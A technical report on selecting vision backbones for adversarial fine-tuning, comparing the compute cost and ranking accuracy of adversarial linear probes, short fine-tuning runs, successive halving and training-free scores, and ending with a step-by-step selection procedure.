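An adversarial linear probe can help narrow down a pool of backbones, but it saves far less compute than you might expect from its few trainable weights. Most of the compute in adversarial training goes into attacking the images, and a probe needs the same attacks as full fine-tuning. Based on the scores in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, five epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning produce a shortlist at least as good as the one from fifty epochs of probing, using about a ninth of the compute.

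### What each method costs

A rough estimate counts each of three operations as one unit of time: a forward pass through the backbone, a backward pass from the loss to the pixels, and computing the gradients of the backbone's weights. It ignores the time spent on the head. Real hardware will not match this exactly, but the ratios between methods should be about right.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps take 20 units of compute per image. With Classic AT, the weight update then takes 3 more units in full fine-tuning but only 1 in a probe, because the gradient for the update stops at the head. TRADES processes both the clean and the attacked image, which doubles the compute for the update.

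| Method | Attack | Update | Units per image and epoch | Units per image, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT-50, Classic AT | 20 | 3 | 23 | 1,150 |
| LP-50, Classic AT | 20 | 1 | 21 | 1,050 |
| FFT-5, Classic AT | 20 | 3 | 23 | 115 |
| FFT-50, TRADES | 20 | 6 | 26 | 1,300 |
| LP-50, TRADES | 20 | 2 | 22 | 1,100 |
| FFT-5, TRADES | 20 | 6 | 26 | 130 |
| Standard FFT, 50 epochs | 0 | 3 | 3 | 150 |
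| Standard LP, stored features | 0 | 1 | 1, once | 1 |

By this count, LP-50 uses 9 per cent less compute than FFT-50 with Classic AT and 15 per cent less with TRADES, while FFT-5 uses 90 per cent less with either. The Guide calls LP-50 a low-cost proxy, but its description of LP-50 as parameter-efficient and FFT-5 as compute-efficient is more precise.

Probing does save memory. Training with AdamW, the benchmark's optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages for every trainable weight, which takes about 1.1 GB for a backbone of 90 million weights at 32-bit precision. Existing implementations of TRADES also hold two forward passes in memory during the update, which a probe can avoid because its update needs only the features. The attack still has to keep one forward pass in memory to backpropagate to the pixels. A probe also has three settings to tune instead of five, and several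 tasks can share one stored backbone.

The estimate leaves out the search for those settings. The Guide fixes this search at 140 minutes per configuration, or 187 GPU-hours per dataset for each method. Using a proxy saves no search time unless its search is shorter, and the benchmark does not show how well LP-50 or FFT-5 would do with a shorter search. Equal search time probably favors FFT-5, since its short runs leave room for more trials.

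### Standard probes

A standard probe takes almost no compute because its features never change. The practitioner can run each training image through the backbone once, store the features and train the head on them for as many epochs as necessary. Random changes to the training images, such as flips and rotations, would require new features each time, but leaving them out is reasonable for a quick comparison. Stored features don't work for an adversarial probe, because the attack alters the images based on the current head, and the head changes after every update.

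On Stanford Cars, storing features for the 6,922 training images and then running a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images would take about 28,000 units. LP-50 with Classic AT takes 7.3 million, about 260 times as much.

Standard probes may have too little robust accuracy to compare backbones. Under 20-step PGD at about 1/255, none of Çağatan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 probes classified more than 3 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so a difference of at most three images would decide the ranking. Robust pretraining does not always prevent this, since Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet backbone had the same problem on Fashion-MNIST. The problem depends on the task, because some of the ordinary backbones that Trivedi and colleagues probed kept measurable robust accuracy.

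A smaller attack would separate the probes, but a ranking at 0.25/255 may not hold at 4/255. Another option is expected robustness, which *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* introduced to compare fully fine-tuned models. It averages accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to the target, so a probe that fails at 3/255 scores higher than one that fails at 1/255. This can change which model looks better. For a ResNet-50 on Caltech256, the fixed recipe gives higher robust accuracy at 4/255 than the scheduled one (40.0 against 34.7 per cent) but lower expected robustness (53.7 against 55.7). For weak probes, the measure would mostly reflect clean accuracy and resistance to very small attacks.

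The practitioner could also rank standard probes by clean accuracy, without running an attack. *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (2020) found that a probe's clean accuracy is a strong indicator of clean accuracy after full fine-tuning. Whether it also indicates robustness depends on how closely clean accuracy and robustness are related. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and ran a factor analysis, a method for describing many measurements with a few hidden variables. A single factor accounted for most of the variation in both clean error and error under l2 attacks.

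That result is encouraging but may overstate the link within a single task. The networks learned from very different amounts of data, down to ten images per class, and some had only their heads trained. A network that has barely learned its task does badly with or without an attack, which would create an overall correlation even if there were none among the well-trained networks. The study also used standard training, so it doesn't cover adversarial fine-tuning.

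### How well the probe would have chosen

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks 80 configurations after both LP-50 and FFT-50, so its tables can be used to test how well choosing by LP-50 would have worked. The calculations below are this report's own. By sum score, seven of the ten best configurations after LP-50 are also among the ten best after FFT-50, compared with 1.25 expected by chance. By Borda score, only one configuration is in both top tens, which is no better than chance.

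All seven shared configurations are large backbones with ordinary pretraining, trained with TRADES. The other three in the probe's top ten have robust pretraining. They are DeiT-small with each loss, which ranks 39th and 29th after full fine-tuning, and ConvNeXt-tiny with TRADES, which ranks 20th.

One of those errors affects the top-ranked configuration. The robust DeiT-small with Classic AT has the highest probe score, but it averages only 37 per cent accuracy over the 30 tests after FFT-50. The best configuration, a ConvNeXt-base pretrained on ImageNet-22k and trained with TRADES, averages 66 per cent, so the regret is 29 percentage points. A configuration chosen at random would have averaged 38 per cent, so using the probe to pick a single configuration to fine-tune would have given no benefit.

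Fully fine-tuning a shortlist of the top few configurations and keeping the best does much better. The next table gives the regret from doing this, in percentage points of mean accuracy. The last column gives the average regret from fine-tuning randomly chosen large backbones with TRADES, without running a proxy.

| Size of shortlist | LP-50, all backbones | FFT-5, all backbones | LP-50, ordinary only | FFT-5, ordinary only | Random large backbones |
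|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Leaving out the robust backbones cuts the regret of LP-50's first choice from 28.7 points to 7.3. That choice becomes EVA02-base with TRADES, which ranks seventh after full fine-tuning. With a shortlist of three, however, the probe does no better than picking large backbones at random, and with six its advantage is only about one point. The random strategy benefits somewhat from hindsight, since the same benchmark showed that size and TRADES help, but a practitioner could reasonably have guessed without a probe that larger backbones would do better.

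The probe is more useful when hardware limits rule out the large backbones. Among the 14 medium backbones fine-tuned with TRADES, the robust ConvNeXt-tiny has the highest probe score. Choosing it gives a regret of 5.9 points, compared with about 17 for choosing a medium backbone at random. The best medium backbone, an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny pretrained in two stages, ranks only eighth by probe score.

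The probe also saves little, if any, compute when the goal is to find the best of all 80 configurations. Fully fine-tuning all 80 takes 98,000 units per training image. Probing them all takes 86,000, and the difference is enough to fine-tune about nine. The best configuration ranks ninth under LP-50, so probing all 80 and then fine-tuning the top nine would use 99.5 per cent of the compute of fine-tuning everything. Under FFT-5 it ranks sixth, and the same procedure would use 18 per cent. Both percentages assume that every backbone takes the same compute to run. The shortlists contain mostly large backbones, so the true percentages would be higher, probably above 100 for the probe.

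These results come from one pool of backbones, with scores summed over six datasets. A practitioner choosing a backbone for one dataset, using validation images, will have noisier scores. Small differences between the top configurations also mean little. The best two are 1.3 points apart, a difference of 0.39 in sum score, which is not much more than the error expected from the limited number of test images.

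### Short fine-tuning and successive halving

FFT-5 gives a better shortlist than LP-50 in the table, even though its overall correlation with FFT-50 is lower, because it makes most of its mistakes further down the ranking, where they don't affect a shortlist. Even so, its top ten shares only four configurations with FFT-50's by sum score and two by Borda score. It finds the best configuration within six places, but that could partly be luck.

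There are good reasons to doubt that short runs predict final performance in general. *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* ranked networks by their accuracy early in standard fine-tuning and found final accuracy hard to predict. Adversarial training can make prediction harder, because learning that starts as late as it does in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* would leave very little to measure after five epochs. FFT-5 in the Guide still worked, perhaps because its settings were tuned for a five-epoch run.

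A short run can also measure ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. This would happen if the final training uses the schedule that starts with clean images, because its first 12 epochs contain no attacks and the short run would stop after five. Compressing the whole schedule into five epochs would avoid this, but it would also give the backbone less time to adapt to the task, and it is unknown how well such a short version predicts the full one.

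Successive halving uses short runs more cautiously. As *A Two-Phase Recall-and-Select Framework for Fast Model Selection* (2024) describes it, the method trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats. For 80 configurations it might work like this:

1. Train all 80 for 5 epochs.
2. Train the best 40 up to epoch 10.
3. Train the best 20 up to epoch 20.
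4. Train the best 10 up to epoch 50.

That comes to 1,100 epochs instead of 4,000. The first cut looks safe on the available evidence, since the ten best FFT-50 configurations all rank in the top 32 after FFT-5. Keeping only 20 at that point would have lost three of them, including the third and fourth best. A first cut by LP-50 would have kept nine of the ten and lost the robust ConvNeXt-base, which ranked 42nd.

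This test is imperfect because FFT-5 is a complete run, whereas successive halving compares unfinished ones. At epoch 5 of a 50-epoch run, the learning rate may still be high, and a model that starts learning late may still be near chance. Successive halving depends on early leaders staying ahead, but late starters may overtake them. The same 2024 paper proposes predicting each model's final performance from its past learning curves on other datasets. For robust fine-tuning, that would require a library of adversarial learning curves, and a model's curve on Caltech256 might be a poor predictor of its curve on Aircraft.

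### Scores that need no trained head

Some scores require no training. One is the adversarial sensitivity score, which measures how far an attack can move the pretrained features. With 20 attack steps, it takes about 40 units of compute per image, and 1,000 images are plenty. But Nern and colleagues found that it did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

They also suggest using the score to tell when a backbone needs full fine-tuning. In their six comparisons, the probe was more robust than the fully fine-tuned model when the score was between 0.98 and 2.11. The two were nearly equal at 2.75, and full fine-tuning was much more robust at 15.7 and 53.2. But the three lowest scores all come from one backbone, and the three highest from another that was tested with a smaller attack. The score also depends on the scale of the features, so a threshold from one backbone would not apply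 to another. The score can help decide how to adapt a backbone, but it is not a good way to choose one.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SynBench*, go further and use no real images. Their method works as follows.

1. Draw artificial images from two classes, each a cloud of random points around its own centre. Vary the distance between the centres so that the best linear classifier ranges from about 55 to almost 100 per cent accuracy.
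2. Run the images through the backbone and describe each class of features by its mean and spread.
3. Calculate the linear classifier that best separates the features when an attacker may move them by ε.
4. Measure how far the correctly classified features are from the boundary, relative to the distance between the classes.
5. Compare this margin with the margin for the original points, which has a known formula.

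If E_feat(a) and E_raw(a) are the average margins over the artificial tasks on which accuracy exceeds a, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_{a_t}^{1} E_{\text{feat}}(a)\,da}{\int_{a_t}^{1} E_{\text{raw}}(a)\,da},$$

where a_t is the lowest accuracy of interest. A higher score means that the backbone preserves more of the original margin. For each distance between the centres, the calculation took 37 seconds for a ViT-B/16 and 81 seconds for the larger ViT-L/16 on one consumer GPU, plus 59 seconds to generate the images.

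Ko and colleagues mainly compare the score with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a corrupted version of it. With a_t = 0.7 and ε = 0, the ViT-B/16 scores 0.33 and the ViT-L/16 scores 0.26, but the larger model's probe is more accurate on clean images (98.0 against 95.0 per cent) and corrupted ones (90.3 against 81.2). The larger model scores higher only when ε is at least 0.6. Both models score far above a ViT-Tiny, at 0.01, so the method can identify a very weak backbone.

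SynBench measures only how far the features would have to move to cross the decision boundary. An attacker changes pixels, and backbones differ in how strongly they amplify those changes. The adversarial sensitivity score measures that amplification but not the distance to the boundary. Neither metric has been shown to predict the robustness of a fully fine-tuned model.

Newer predictors mostly target clean accuracy. *Benchmarking Transferability* lists several, including LogME and ETran, and notes that most were designed for full fine-tuning. *Feature Space Perturbation* (2025) perturbs the features of the training images before applying such a metric, and tests the result for full fine-tuning and for training only the last block or the final layer. The method does not attack the images themselves. Using any of these predictors to choose a backbone for adversarial fine-tuning would depend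 on clean and robust accuracy rising together, as ranking standard probes by clean accuracy does.

### A procedure for choosing

This procedure is for a practitioner who plans to use adversarial full fine-tuning but can't try every backbone. The experiments directly support some of the steps, and the others are based on judgement.

1. Decide on the final training recipe first, including the attack, its size, the loss and any schedule. There is good evidence for this step, since changing the attack schedule alone can change which backbone is best. No proxy can anticipate the result of a recipe that the practitioner has not chosen yet.

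2. Remove backbones that are too large to deploy, and favour the larger ones among the rest. The Guide supports this up to 90 million weights. Applying it to much larger models is a guess.

3. Rank robust and ordinary backbones separately. The evidence for this is also strong, as the three wrong entries in the probe's top ten show. The probe is a poor guide within the robust group, where it puts the best of ten configurations seventh. If the pool has only a few robust backbones, it is simpler to fine-tune the largest one or two without probing them.

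4. Score the ordinary backbones with a short adversarial fine-tuning run if compute is the main constraint, or with an adversarial probe if memory is. Use the same attack as in the final training, which is a sensible precaution that no experiment has tested on its own. For the loss, matching is less important. The TRADES probe ranks backbones better overall even for Classic AT fine-tuning. Among ordinary backbones, the Classic AT probe puts the eventual Classic AT winner, Swin-base, first and the TRADES probe puts it second, so a shortlist of two would include it either way.

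5. Rank by average accuracy and look at accuracy under attack separately. If most probes are near zero under attack, treat them as tied there. The Borda score's failure in the benchmark supports this step.

6. Keep about six configurations, and choose at least one of them without the proxy. The number six is a judgement based on a single benchmark. The second part has support from Renggli and colleagues, who chose among 46 models for 19 tasks. Taking one model by its general reputation, such as ImageNet accuracy, and the rest by linear probe worked better than using probes alone, especially in the full pool. Their study measured clean accuracy, but the reasoning applies here too, because a model chosen in another way is less likely to share the probe's blind spots.

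7. Fully fine-tune the shortlist with the final recipe, and tune the learning rate for each backbone. Repeat the run with another random seed if two candidates are within a point or two of each other. How many repeats are worthwhile is a matter of budget, since the benchmark has none to learn from.

8. Compare the finished models on validation images with AutoAttack and its worst-case scoring, because Croce and Hein's results show that weaker attacks can put models in the wrong order. Then measure the chosen model once on test images that played no part in the selection.

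A practitioner who plans to keep the backbone frozen can skip most of this, because the adversarial probe is then the final model. They can compare backbones by the probes' accuracy under AutoAttack.
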